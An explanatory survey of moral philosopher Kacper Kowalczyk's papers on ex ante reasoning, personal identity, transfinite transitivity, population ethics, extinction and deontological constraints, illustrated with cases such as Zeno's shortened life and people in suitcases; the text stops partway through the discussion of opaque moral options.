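# Kacper Kowalczyk's papers on ex ante reasoning, population ethics and risk

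## The papers and the principles they rely on

Kacper Kowalczyk is a moral philosopher who writes on the ethics of risk and on population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. He submitted his doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford in 2020, and he lists University College London as his affiliation in his 2022 and 2024 papers. Most of his work concerns what people owe one another when nobody can tell who will gain or lose from a choice, or who will exist because of it.

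### The papers in order of date

Kowalczyk's *Persons, Populations, and Value* (2020) consists of six self-contained papers. Chapters 2, 4 and 5 later became journal articles under the same titles. Chapter 1, "Intrinsic Concerns without Extended Selves", contains two arguments that personal identity does not matter in morality. In Chapter 3, "Egalitarianism and Population Size", he argues that egalitarians face familiar objections once a choice can change the number of people. In Chapter 6, "Transfinite Transitivity and Rational Choice", he defends the principles about infinite sequences of comparisons that he introduces in Chapter 5.

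PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed seven articles by Kowalczyk in 2025. He is the sole author unless the entry names a co-author.

- *Transfinitely Transitive Value* (Philosophical Quarterly, 2021). Adding a good life makes the world better, adding a bad life makes it worse, and adding a neutral life leaves it equally good.
- *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022), in Synthese. Mark Johnston's attempt to show that a popular metaphysics of persons would wreck ordinary morality does not succeed.
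- *People in Suitcases* (2023), in the Journal of Moral Philosophy; PhilArchive gives the year as 2022. Deontological constraints, which are prohibitions on harming someone even when this would prevent greater harm to others, fit badly with acting in everyone's interest when decisions come one after another.
- *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* (Analysis, 2024). A difficulty faces the view that many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size, and the difficulty does not depend on aversion to risk.
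- *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), with Nikhil Venkatesh, in The Monist for April. Aversion to risk does not give us good reason to hasten human extinction.
- *Opaque Options* (2024), with Aidan Penn, in Philosophical Studies for August. Moral options, which are permissions to do less than what is impartially best, are hard to reconcile with justifying one's choices to each person.
- *Saving Fanaticism*, forthcoming in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy according to both the manuscript and PhilArchive. Where lives are at stake, a tiny chance of saving enough people is better than the certainty of saving a few.

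The 2025 list had nothing dated after 2024 except the forthcoming paper. It also had no separate paper on person-affecting views under uncertainty, although those views matter a good deal to the subject. Only the paper with Venkatesh and, briefly, *Saving Fanaticism* discuss human extinction directly. Any implications the other papers have for it must be inferred.

### Reading by rows and reading by columns

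Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment and two patients, Ada and Ben. One has an early form of a disease and the other a late form, and each patient is equally likely to have either form. Before the test results arrive, the doctors must decide whether to prepare the treatment for the early form, which would give the patient with that form ten more years of life, or for the late form, which would give the other patient nine. In state 1, Ada has the early form and Ben the late one. In state 2, the reverse is true.

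| Extra years of life | Treat early form, state 1 | Treat early form, state 2 | Treat late form, state 1 | Treat late form, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Kowalczyk calls cases like this opaque: the doctors know how many people they will help, but not which individual will be in which position.

Each row shows a person's prospect, meaning the possible results for that person and their probabilities. Ada and Ben each have an even chance of ten years if the doctors treat the early form, and an even chance of nine if they treat the late form. Under the principle of ex ante Pareto, one should not choose an option if another available option gives everyone affected a better prospect, so the doctors should not treat the late form. "Ex ante" here means judging an option by people's prospects beforehand, while "ex post" means judging it by the outcomes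 it may lead to.

Ex ante Pareto is attractive because both patients would agree to the choice. A doctor who treated the late form would override what Ada wants for her own sake and what Ben wants for his, and it is hard to see for whose sake the doctor would be acting. Kowalczyk and Penn connect this thought with an ideal that choices be justifiable to each individual. But the patients may no longer agree once they have the test results. In state 1, Ben turns out to have lost nine years he could have had, and a critic of ex ante Pareto can point out that the doctors knew all along that somebody would be in his position.

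The columns show the choice in each state. In state 1 it is between ten years for Ada and nine for Ben, and in state 2 it is between ten for Ben and nine for Ada. According to statewise dominance, if one option should be chosen whichever state is the true one, it should be chosen before the state is known. This looks like a basic rule of rationality. If the doctors already know that they would treat the early form after either test result, they would learn nothing relevant to the decision by waiting for the result. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk uses a closely related rule, on which two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. He notes that other writers have often described this sort of principle as a basic demand of rationality.

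We can't reach a verdict from the columns without deciding how Ada's ten years compare with Ben's nine. Impartiality, the principle that it does not matter which people receive a given pattern of benefits and harms, settles this. It makes ten years for Ada and nothing for Ben exactly as good as the reverse. Ten years for one patient is then better than nine for the other in both states, so the columns lead to the same verdict as the rows. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh rely on the same idea when they describe an impartial policy-maker who does not care who gets which benefit, though they grant that one can reasonably reject the argument they build on it.

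With a small change to the case, the rows and columns point to different treatments. Suppose that the early form responds only to a marrow graft, which the doctors would have to take from the other patient by force. Suppose also that losing the marrow hurts but is a far smaller loss than a year of life. Someone who accepts a constraint against such force will favour treating the late form in both state 1 and state 2, so by statewise dominance the doctors should treat the late form. Yet Ada and Ben each still have a better prospect if the doctors treat the early form. We therefore have to give up the constraint or one of the two principles.

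### People who may never exist

Ada and Ben exist whatever the doctors do, but many choices affect who comes into existence. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the example of someone who can have one child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. Their table has a row for each possible child, with a dash wherever that child would not exist. This makes it hard to compare the options row by row, because saying that one gives a child a better prospect than the other requires saying whether existing can be better for somebody than never existing. Ex ante Pareto doesn't settle that question.

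Many people have person-affecting intuitions here. On a person-affecting view, how a person's welfare counts depends on whether they already exist or would exist anyway, so creating happy people is usually not required. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child who would be happy seem to wrong nobody, but they would clearly do wrong if they neglected a child they already had.

This distinction matters most for extinction, which can be bad in two ways. A catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill everyone then alive and prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. The deaths are a disaster on any plausible view, but the absence of later people is a further loss only if it is worse, other things being equal, for good lives not to come about. If everyone freely decided to have no children and lived out a contented old age, humanity would die out without any life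 ending early. Someone with a person-affecting view might find little to regret apart from the effects on the last generation, while someone who gave possible future people equal weight could regard it as the greatest possible loss, assuming that their lives would have been good.

That assumption matters because the future might also be miserable. Many who deny that there is reason to create happy people still think there is reason not to create unhappy ones, a combination that philosophers call the procreative asymmetry. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his earlier paper, which argues that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people ought not to have children. The asymmetry can seem to support that view because it treats a child's possible misery as a reason against having the child, but possible happiness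 as no reason in favour. The argument for hastening extinction that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh criticise starts from the premise that present people and possible future people count equally, and does not rely on the asymmetry.

### Does it matter who is who?

To apply a person-affecting view, one has to know whether a stretch of good life would belong to someone who already exists or to a new person. Kowalczyk begins his thesis with an example from the philosopher John Broome that makes this distinction seem a strange thing to care about. In one case, a premature baby can be saved, but her sibling would then have a lower standard of living. In the other, the second child does not yet exist but would come into existence a moment later. On graphs of wellbeing over time, the two cases differ by a tiny blip, the baby's very short life so far. Many people still feel that the blip is decisive, because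 the parents would prolong a life in the first case and create one in the second.

Well-known theories also depend on facts about personal identity. An average utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of the people in them, will prefer prolonging good lives to starting new ones. Egalitarians want good years spread out so that whole lives go equally well, which also requires knowing which years belong to which person. Identity might also matter to what is permissible even if it makes no difference to what is good. Kowalczyk borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about whether one may impose a hardship on a child for the child's own later benefit, and whether one may do so for a similar benefit to the child's younger brother.

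The thesis's central theme is that personal identity matters less to morality than most of us think. The main argument of Chapter 1 starts from a case of fission, in which surgeons divide Derek's brain and transplant each half into the healthy body of a different brother. Both patients, Lefty and Righty, wake up believing that they are Derek. Philosophers have variously held that Derek survives as neither of them, as just one, or as both, and some that two people shared his body all along. On the usual reading, Parfit's argument works only if Derek is not both, so a critic can reject it by adopting a different account of what happens to Derek. Kowalczyk wants an argument that works on every such account.

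Kowalczyk tests the importance of identity with the modest principle that it is in some way bad when people, through no fault of their own, suffer burdens without counterbalancing benefits. Suppose that Derek makes a sacrifice before the operation and that Lefty benefits from it afterwards. If the right half of the brain is destroyed on the way to the operating room, Derek is plainly Lefty, so he is compensated. But suppose that surgeons on Mars successfully transplant the right half. If Derek survives as neither patient, he is not compensated, and someone on Earth might have to fly to Mars to find out whether anything bad had happened on Earth. If instead two people shared the body all along, whether a pointless sacrifice by Derek was bad for one person or two depends on whether an operation many years later succeeds. And if Derek survives as both patients, whether Righty's present sacrifice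 for Lefty is a sacrifice for himself can depend on the details of surgery long ago. Kowalczyk argues that badness cannot depend on remote facts in this way, and so cannot depend on personal identity.

A sceptic will object to that last step, since plenty of things have value because of something far away. Kowalczyk considers several, including the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. He answers that the pen arguably owes its extra value to its good effects in the past, whereas Derek's sacrifice need not affect what happens on Mars or spoil any wider pattern of value. This is a good answer to those examples, but it is less decisive against someone who thinks that compensation in particular depends on what happens elsewhere, since it links a burden at one time to a benefit at another. Kowalczyk also extends the argument to people who live extremely long lives and change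 gradually in mind and body, as we do, so it does not rest on brain surgery alone.

Kowalczyk concludes only that, if the arguments work, what matters cannot depend on how person-stages, the momentary slices of a life, are grouped into persons. Equality between stages, or their average welfare, might still matter, so it does not follow that one should simply add up all the welfare there will ever be. The bearing on extinction is an inference. If the difference between continuing a life and starting one carries little moral weight, person-affecting views lose part of their support, and the absence of future people becomes harder to dismiss.

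### *Johnston versus Johnston*

In *Johnston versus Johnston*, Kowalczyk rejects an argument against the importance of persons. The argument is directed at worm theory, on which a person stretches through time by having different parts at different times, much as a body stretches through space. On this theory, you have a part that consists of all your stages up to yesterday. Johnston calls such a part a personite, and it looks so much like a person that it seems to deserve the same moral status. According to Eklund (2019), in *The existence of personites*, this would make it questionable to accept hardship now for a later benefit, and every punishment would fall partly on the innocent, namely on personites that did not exist at the time of the crime. Johnston concludes that something is wrong with worm theory and with the naturalistic picture of the world behind it.

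Johnston argues that a personite has moral status because it is an exact duplicate of some possible shorter-lived person, and moral status depends only on what a thing is like in itself. Kowalczyk replies that a cat minus its tail is a duplicate of some possible tailless cat, so by the same reasoning every cat would contain a great many cats. The reasoning must therefore contain a mistake, one that has nothing to do with ethics or time. He suggests that a duplicate can lack the status of the original when it is part of a larger thing that has that status, though he admits that he may not have found the right restriction. Johnston also argues that it cannot matter whether a series of stages stops or carries on. Kowalczyk answers that one could just as easily argue the reverse, that this does matter because it is part of what makes something a person.

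In case personites do have moral status, Kowalczyk proposes restating the ethics of compensation in terms of psychological continuity, the chains of memory and intention that link one stage to another. Suppose a man spends a hard month learning Hungarian before a summer in Budapest. Some of his personites do the studying but cease to exist before the trip. The stages that study are still psychologically linked to the later stages in Budapest, so the pleasure there can make up for the work, whichever person or personite we have in mind.

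Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, accepts that Johnston's arguments succeed against worm theory but holds that they fail if the word "person" refers to momentary stages. Kowalczyk thinks this reply is not general enough, because the puzzle about cats would remain. Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, argues that we must still give up either personites or central intuitions of ordinary morality. Kowalczyk worries more about what he calls the Person Problem, the question of why persons should matter at all. He writes that this problem does not depend on worm theory, because even if people were immaterial souls, one could still ask why it matters that a later benefit goes to the same soul that bore the earlier burden.

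## Whether adding good lives makes the world better (2020–2021)

In *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, Kowalczyk (2021) argues that good lives make the world better and bad lives make it worse, where a life is good or bad if it is so for the person who lives it. His argument is built around a thought similar to one suggested by Broome's example of a premature baby who has been alive for only a moment, which we can imagine as short as we like. If so short a time alive cannot make a great difference, the value of starting a life cannot be wholly unlike the value of prolonging one.

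The argument relies on an extension of transitivity called transfinite transitivity. Under ordinary transitivity, if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It follows that if each item in a finite chain is at least as good as the next, the first is at least as good as the last. Transfinite transitivity applies to infinite chains that approach a limit, as the numbers 1, ½, ¼ and so on approach 0. If each item in such a chain is at least as good as the next, the first is at least as good as the limit. Kowalczyk also uses versions of the principle for "better than", "worse than" and "equally good".

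### Shortening Zeno's life

Suppose we add a man called Zeno to the world without affecting anyone else. His life lasts 80 years and is constantly neutral, which means it is equally good for him however long it lasts. We then halve the length of his life again and again.

| Outcome | Zeno | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Neutral life of 80 years | Unaffected |
| A2 | The same life, cut short at 40 years | Unaffected |
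| A3 | The same life, cut short at 20 years | Unaffected |
| … | … | … |
| A | Never exists | Unaffected |

A1 is exactly as good as A2, A2 as good as A3, and so on, by Pareto indifference, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same people and everyone is equally well off in both. Kowalczyk claims that the sequence approaches A, since far enough along it the world differs from A for only a fraction of a second. He also supposes that Zeno's life has no first moment, just as there is no smallest number above zero, so shrinking it to nothing does not leave an instant behind. By transfinite transitivity, A1 is exactly as good as A. The result also holds for a neutral life with a first moment, because the one extra neutral instant makes no difference to Zeno.

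If Zeno's life is constantly bad, so that more of it is always worse for him, each halving is an improvement. A1 is then worse than A2, which is worse than A3, and so on, so by transfinite transitivity A1 is worse than A. If his life is constantly good, each halving makes things worse, so A1 is better than A. These two versions need a stronger Pareto principle, on which an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

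Because real lives have ups and downs, Kowalczyk compares any given life with a constantly neutral one. Adding Zeno with a neutral life leaves the world just as good as before. Replacing that life with one better for him improves the world, so by transitivity the resulting world is better than the one without him. The same reasoning shows that adding a life worse than a neutral one makes the world worse.

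### What the argument rules out

To apply this result to familiar theories, Kowalczyk assumes that a life has zero welfare if it is just as good as a constantly neutral one. Average utilitarianism then fails because it implies that adding a bad life can make the world better. If two people each have a welfare of −10, for example, adding a third at −5 raises the average to about −8.3. Critical-level utilitarianism fails because it implies that adding a good life can make the world worse. It subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding up the results, so if that amount is 4, adding someone with a welfare of 2 lowers the total.

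Many people think that adding a happy person is neutral. Broome argued that this conflicts with ordinary transitivity if it means that the world is exactly as good either way. Adding Zeno with a good life and adding him with an even better one would then both be exactly as good as leaving him out, and so as good as each other, although the second is better for him and worse for nobody. Defenders of neutrality can reply that the worlds with and without him are incomparable, so neither is better. Transfinite transitivity rules out this reply too, because it implies that the world with his good life is better. But Kowalczyk notes that views of this sort are compatible with a weaker principle, transfinite acyclicity, on which a sequence of worse and worse outcomes cannot have a limit that is better than its first member.

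The argument also leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any large population of very happy people, there is a better and much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 100 each, and we add 990 people with constantly neutral lives. Each addition leaves the world exactly as good, and average welfare falls to 1. If we then share the welfare equally and raise the total slightly, all 1,000 people have 1.01 each. Total welfare, average welfare and equality have all gone up, so this world is surely better than the unequal one, and therefore better than the original world of ten people. Anyone who can't accept this must reject a premise, and many will suspect the least familiar one.

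Kowalczyk's method can also be used more constructively, to extend theories about populations of equal size to populations of different sizes. To compare one person at 10 with three people at 5, we add two neutral lives to the smaller population and then compare two populations of three. A utilitarian about populations of equal size will prefer a total of 15 to a total of 10, and so becomes a total utilitarian about populations of any size. Egalitarians and others can extend their theories in the same way.

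### Can a sequence of people end in nobody?

Someone who thinks an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody will ask whom Zeno's existence is better for. Kowalczyk does not claim that it is better for Zeno. The world without Zeno arguably has no value for him, good or bad, so we cannot apply transfinite transitivity to what is good for him. That world does have value overall, though, which is enough for the argument. This reply avoids a hard question about non-existence, but it won't persuade the objector, who will take the absence of anyone who benefits as a reason to think the argument has gone wrong.

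Zeno's life also has to be endlessly divisible. If time comes in smallest units, we cannot keep halving it, but Kowalczyk points out that physicists routinely treat time as continuous. He takes more seriously the possibility that nothing very short could count as a life. Suppose the minimum is one day. We can still repeatedly halve the excess over one day, cutting a life of 30,000 days to 15,000.5, then 7,500.75, and so on towards exactly one day. If a life must last longer than a day, Zeno does not exist at the limit and the argument works. If a life can last exactly a day, the argument shows only that a long neutral life is as good as the shortest possible one. Kowalczyk finds the first reading slightly more natural, but it is uncomfortable for a conclusion about the value of every possible person to depend on which reading is right.

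The most serious doubt is whether a world with Zeno in it can get arbitrarily close to a world without him. To show that the idea is coherent, Kowalczyk treats each life as a point on a graph, with length on one axis and welfare on the other, and puts non-existence at the origin. By Pythagoras' theorem, a life of 40 years with a welfare of 30 is then 50 units from non-existence. As a neutral life gets shorter, its distance from the origin approaches zero. He offers this only as a toy model and consistency check. An opponent could use a different measure, on which each extra person adds a fixed distance however briefly they live. Kowalczyk thinks it implausible to treat the number of people as a separate dimension of closeness, but those who see creating someone as different in kind from prolonging a life may well disagree.

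Transfinite transitivity is a weaker requirement than the better-known principle of continuity. Continuity requires that if every outcome in a converging sequence is at least as good as some fixed outcome, the limit is too. Suppose that any amount of love in a life outweighs any amount of money, and consider a sequence of lives with no money and 80 units of love, then 40, then 20, and so on. Each is better than a life with money alone, but their limit, a life with neither love nor money, is worse than the life with money. This ranking violates continuity but not transfinite transitivity.

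### Support from rational choice

In Chapter 6 of his thesis, "Transfinite Transitivity and Rational Choice", Kowalczyk argues that if ordinary transitivity is justified by its role in rational choice, so is transfinite transitivity.

Ordinary transitivity helps guarantee that a finite list of options has a best one, but infinite lists often have none. If you may name any sum below $100, for example, you could always have named a larger one. Kowalczyk attributes this to a missing limit, since $100 itself is not an option. He therefore considers only compact sets of options, in which every sequence has a subsequence that approaches an option in the set. When all options can be compared and ordinary transitivity holds, every infinite compact set has a best option if and only if "worse than" is transfinitely transitive. Kowalczyk credits this result to earlier work in economics.

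He also defends the principle with money pumps, in which someone's own standards lead them to pay for something they could have had for free. Suppose it is permissible to create Zeno with a constantly bad life of 80 years. We let someone choose, at no charge, between not creating him, creating him with that life, creating him with only 40 years of it, and so on. Whatever they choose, we then offer the next option on the list for a tiny fee. If they chose to create him, they should pay, because halving a miserable life is worth a tiny fee. If they chose not to create him, they may pay to create him, since we supposed this is permissible. So they may end up paying for something that was free at the start.

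A permission not to create people with good lives does not cause the same problem. If leaving Zeno out costs nothing, someone can do that and stop there. Kowalczyk infers a weak form of the procreative asymmetry, on which, other things being equal, there is more reason against adding a bad life than against failing to add a good one. This is compatible with complete symmetry in value, where a good life adds as much as an equally bad one takes away. He admits that he has not proved that no money pump works for good lives. It also seems odd to explain what is wrong with creating a miserable child by the risk of paying needless costs, even if, as he says, those costs may fall on other people.

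In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) consider theories that support stronger forms of the asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person is wrong because it harms them, while not creating a happy person harms nobody. They prove that every such theory has at least one of four bad implications, including an absurd form of sadism and permission to allow unlimited harm. Kowalczyk's explanation does not rely on harm, but it establishes much less, since it does not show that we may refrain from creating happy people.

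The support from rational choice covers only the version for "worse than", which concerns chains in which each option is worse than the next. Kowalczyk needs this version to show that bad lives make the world worse. To show that good lives make it better, he needs the version for "better than", which is not required for best options to exist. In the thesis, he calls the claim about good lives much more controversial.

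Two puzzles in the same chapter also raise the question of closeness. In Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and expels her from Eden if she accepts every slice. Each slice seems to make her better off, but the limit, in which she takes them all, is a disaster. Kowalczyk replies that if she is suddenly thrown out at the end, the earlier outcomes were not approaching expulsion. If each slice brings her departure closer, they do approach it, but then her willingness to trade Eden for slivers of apple is unreasonable. A critic could say that Zeno's disappearance is as abrupt as Eve's sudden expulsion.

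The other puzzle involves infinitely many people and a single dose of a potion. The first person would gain 2 units of welfare from drinking it, the second 4, the third 8, and so on. Impartiality implies that it is always better to pass the potion on, but if everyone passes it on, nobody drinks it. If we treat this outcome as the limit, transfinite transitivity implies that it is better than letting the first person drink, although it is worse for that person and better for nobody. Kowalczyk presents this as proof that the principles cannot all be combined with this notion of a limit. It is also a reason to be careful about where to apply transfinite transitivity.

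### Egalitarians and extra people

In Chapter 3 of the thesis, "Egalitarianism and Population Size", Kowalczyk asks whether concern for equality offers a better way to value extra lives. Those he calls communal egalitarians add up welfare and subtract something for inequality. They face the levelling-down objection. If Ann has 200 and Bob has 100, their view implies that reducing Ann to 100 is an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody. Weighted egalitarians avoid this by adding up everyone's welfare with more weight for those who rank lower, so a loss to Ann always lowers the total.

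Kowalczyk argues that weighted egalitarians have little choice about the weights. A choice between two policies should not depend on whether there is also an unaffected person who is worse off, or better off, than everybody else. Otherwise we might need to research the welfare of the Incas before setting our own redistributive policies. These principles imply the geometric Gini, in which people are ranked from worst off to best off and each person's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous person's. If the fraction is 0.8, the worst-off person's welfare counts in full, the next person's counts for 0.8 and the next for 0.64.

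The formula gives strange results when the number of people changes:

| Population | Welfare levels | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original two people | 1, 10 | 9 |
| Add six people with good lives | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 6.05 |
| Add one person with a bad life | −1, 1, 10 | 6.2 |

Extending the geometric Gini to populations of different sizes in this way apparently makes it better to add one miserable person than six mildly happy ones, because the six push the best-off person further up the ranking, where that person's welfare counts for less. Concern for equality doesn't explain this, since the population with the six is more equal by several measures. It also doesn't explain why a third person with 100 adds only 64 when two people already have 100 each. Kowalczyk concludes that egalitarians should return to the communal view and face the levelling-down objection, though he allows that they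 might instead extend the geometric Gini in some other way.

This chapter bears indirectly on the far future, though Kowalczyk does not spell this out. With a proportion of 0.8, a population of equally happy people, however large, is worth no more than five such lives. On that view, an enormous future would add very little to a world that already contained a few dozen happy people. If the geometric Gini is not a credible form of egalitarianism, concern for equality gives us less reason to set such a low limit on the value of the future.

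### The loss of a good future

The Zeno argument's implications for extinction are also an inference. If each additional good life makes the world better, then a long and happy future is better than an early end, other things being equal. A last generation that freely chose to have no children would leave a worse world than it could have left, even if it wronged nobody. But this conclusion is about value, and under the weak asymmetry people might still be permitted not to create the better world. The conclusion also holds only if future lives would be good.

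Elliott Thornley, another philosopher who works on population ethics, reaches related conclusions without infinite sequences. *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a new person, Leah. Emile has a welfare of 5 before he enters, and whoever comes out has a welfare of 4. With a critical level of 4, the result is worth 9 − 4 = 5 if this is one life, but only (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if it is two, and a few cells could determine which it is. Thornley also argues against views with a range of critical levels, on which adding some lives is incomparable with adding none. These are among the views that Kowalczyk's weaker principle does not rule out. Thornley argues that we should be more confident in simply adding up welfare, and should therefore do more to prevent premature extinction. Defenders of a critical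 level could make the deduction grow gradually as more cells change, though he also objects to that.

Thornley's argument against person-affecting views in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses fission, as Kowalczyk's first chapter does. He asks whether the two people who result when Anna's brain is split count as extra people. If they do, a person-affecting view can imply that we shouldn't split her even when splitting seems better for her and good for both of them. If they don't, the view has to favour creating many such people, so it has the same problems that made total utilitarianism unattractive. For example, if humans reproduced by splitting, the present generation might have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for less than a one-in-a-million chance of a vast future. Thornley finds this about as hard to accept as the same sacrifice for ordinary future people,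 but admits he has no further argument on that point. He adds that rejecting person-affecting views does not by itself commit us to prioritising preventing extinction over saving children now.

Kowalczyk compares outcomes that are certain, but real choices about extinction involve risk. In *Population ethics under risk*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) show that uncertainty does not make population ethics any easier. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can meet certain short lists of plausible conditions, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson use statewise dominance to prove similar impossibility results for gambles. Ranking gambles by their expected total welfare also leads to the repugnant conclusion.

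Statewise dominance extends Kowalczyk's conclusion to some risky cases. If a policy would add good lives in every possible state and make nobody worse off, it is better. But a costly defence against asteroids is not better in every state, because if no asteroid is coming, people will have paid for nothing. To assess it, we need some way to weigh a probable small loss against an improbable enormous one. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, defend a utilitarian answer for policies that involve risk and affect the size of the population. On the standard version, we multiply the total welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth a great deal if the future would be long and good.

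## Acting in everyone's interest: constraints, options and the claims of the worse off (2022–2024)

Most people believe that we may not kill one person to save two, that we need not give up a leg to save a stranger's life, and that no number of lost fingers matters more than somebody's life. These beliefs are hard to reconcile with adding up expected welfare. In three papers, Kowalczyk argues that each of them also conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that we should not choose an option whose prospect is worse for everyone affected. In each paper he describes a case in which fog or a closed suitcase hides who will gain and who will lose.

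He takes this method largely from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In one example, described in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Limits of Kindness*, a rower can go left and save someone in 3 hours, or go right and save someone else in 2.5. If each person is equally likely to be on either side, going right gives both of them a better prospect. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Hare argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody, even when egalitarians or believers in constraints would object. He reasons that we may act in one person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and that many such dealings can add up to an interaction with a group.

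### Three people in suitcases

In the main case of *People in Suitcases*, Aye, Bea and Cee are each inside a closed suitcase. Two suitcases are on a railway track, in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever that topples the footbridge suitcase onto the track, killing the person inside but stopping the trolley before it reaches the other two. Each person has a 1/3 chance of dying if you push the lever and a 2/3 chance if you don't.

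All three would want you to push. Yet if everyone could see that Aye was on the footbridge, many people would say that you must not kill her to save the others. Kowalczyk calls the view that accepts both verdicts "ex-ante deontology". It is appealing because constraints seem to protect people from sacrifices for which they get nothing in return, and when no one knows who is on the footbridge, pushing gives everyone a better chance of survival. Hare and another philosopher, Kieran Setiya, have proposed different compromises.

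| View | Nobody knows who is where | Everyone knows who is where |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Orthodox deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Hare | Push | Either is permissible |
| Setiya | Either is permissible | Don't push |

Ex-ante deontology has a problem with sequences of decisions. Suppose it is noon and the trolley will arrive at 13:15. The lever is so rusty that you must push it from now until then, but by 13:00 everyone will have peeked out of their suitcases. At noon pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At 13:00 you see that Aye is on the footbridge. Pushing is no longer in her interest, so you have to stop. Two people die, as they would have if you had walked away at noon, and Aye suffers a mild trauma from seeing how close she came to a terrible death.

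A more sophisticated follower of the view would predict this change of mind and walk away at noon. But suppose the lever works smoothly, and you can push it at noon or at 13:00. If you push at noon, the two survivors will suffer a mild trauma from an extra hour of the victim's screams. Everyone would do best if you pushed at 13:00, but you know that you would then refuse. So you push at noon, and the survivors suffer needlessly. You have also accepted a worse outcome to avoid learning something relevant. Kowalczyk adds a version in which you already know who is where but the three people don't, and they beg you to take a pill that will make you forget.

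You could instead be resolute and stick to the plan that was best for everyone at the start, pushing at 13:00 even though you can now see Aye. Judith Jarvis Thomson once defended a view like this. It avoids the pointless suffering, but it makes what you may do depend on what you used to know. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that you would face this choice in 2020, when you could see everyone's position. On this view, whether you may kill Aye in 2020 depends on whether you also foresaw that she would be the one on the footbridge. Kowalczyk finds this very hard to believe. It would also mean that we could no longer trust our intuitions about such cases, since the right answer might depend on something in the distant past.

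He thinks no other compromise will do better, and gives a general argument. Suppose that a coin toss will settle whether you can take 6 units of welfare from Bea to give Aye 10, or take 6 from Aye to give Bea 10. Intervening after only one of the results would favour one person arbitrarily. Always intervening gives each person an expected gain of 2, while never intervening gives each 0. If people should maximise their expected gains, ex ante Pareto rules out never intervening. You should therefore plan to intervene either way, and carry out the plan once the coin has landed. If past ignorance is irrelevant, you should also impose the loss when there was never a coin. Aye and Bea would each choose this behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of the two they were.

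An orthodox deontologist can reject ex ante Pareto and refuse to push the lever even when nobody knows who is where. Kowalczyk answers with a variant of one of Hare's cases, which adds a second track with its own trolley and suitcases that contain only sand. You can move Aye's suitcase to the matching position on the second track, or Aye's and Bea's, or all three. Moving any of them topples the second track's footbridge suitcase, which stops the second trolley. Each move cuts one person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and makes no difference to anyone else. It is hard to explain to Aye why you won't move her suitcase, and then to Bea why you moved only Aye's. Moving all three has exactly the same effect on them as pushing the lever would.

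A deontologist can reply that the second move creates a 2/3 chance of using one person to save another, and that the third makes this certain. Kowalczyk calls this reply causal fetishism, because it puts the way people die above their interests. Many deontologists will agree that they do this but deny that it is a fetish, since they have always thought that it matters how a death comes about. But they still have to tell Bea that they are leaving her with twice the risk of death to respect a constraint that was supposed to protect her.

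Removing the uncertainty doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that Aye is on the footbridge and will live, while Bea and Cee will die. Cee asks you to swap Aye and Bea and then topple Bea's suitcase. Cee would then survive, while Aye would still live and Bea would still die. But this would be using Bea, so a deontologist tells you to leave her on the footbridge. Bea then lives, and Aye and Cee die. Aye can make the same request about Cee, and the next round brings you back to the start. Kowalczyk concludes that deontologists can't even promise to help someone whenever doing so makes nobody worse off, and that we should give up constraints.

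The blog essay *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* enthusiastically endorses the paper and claims that deontologists have no plausible reply. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that many of the examples concern deontologists who fall back on consequentialism, rather than pure deontologists. The objection is fair for the lever cases, which target compromises. The two-track case does challenge orthodox deontologists, but only if they agree that it is wrong to ignore the only person with anything at stake. Academic discussion has been sparse. In 2025, PhilArchive listed two citations for *People in Suitcases* and none for the other two papers.

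### Your leg or a stranger's life

Someone who gives up constraints can still think that morality leaves us some freedom to favour ourselves. Kowalczyk and Penn examine this freedom in *Opaque Options*. In their example, you and a stranger have washed up on separate islands. You need a dose of medicine to save your leg, and the stranger needs one to save their life. A ship with a single dose is heading for the closer island, but because of fog nobody knows which of you is there. You can radio the ship to send it to the farther island, but whoever it saves will then wait longer in pain.

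If you are on the farther island, redirecting the ship saves your leg instead of the stranger's life, and believers in moral options allow you to do that. If you are on the closer island, redirecting it saves the stranger at the cost of your leg, which is generous and permissible. It seems to follow that you may redirect the ship without knowing which island you are on. But whether or not you redirect it, you have a 50% chance of keeping your leg and the stranger has a 50% chance of surviving. Redirecting only adds a delay, so it gives both of you a worse prospect.

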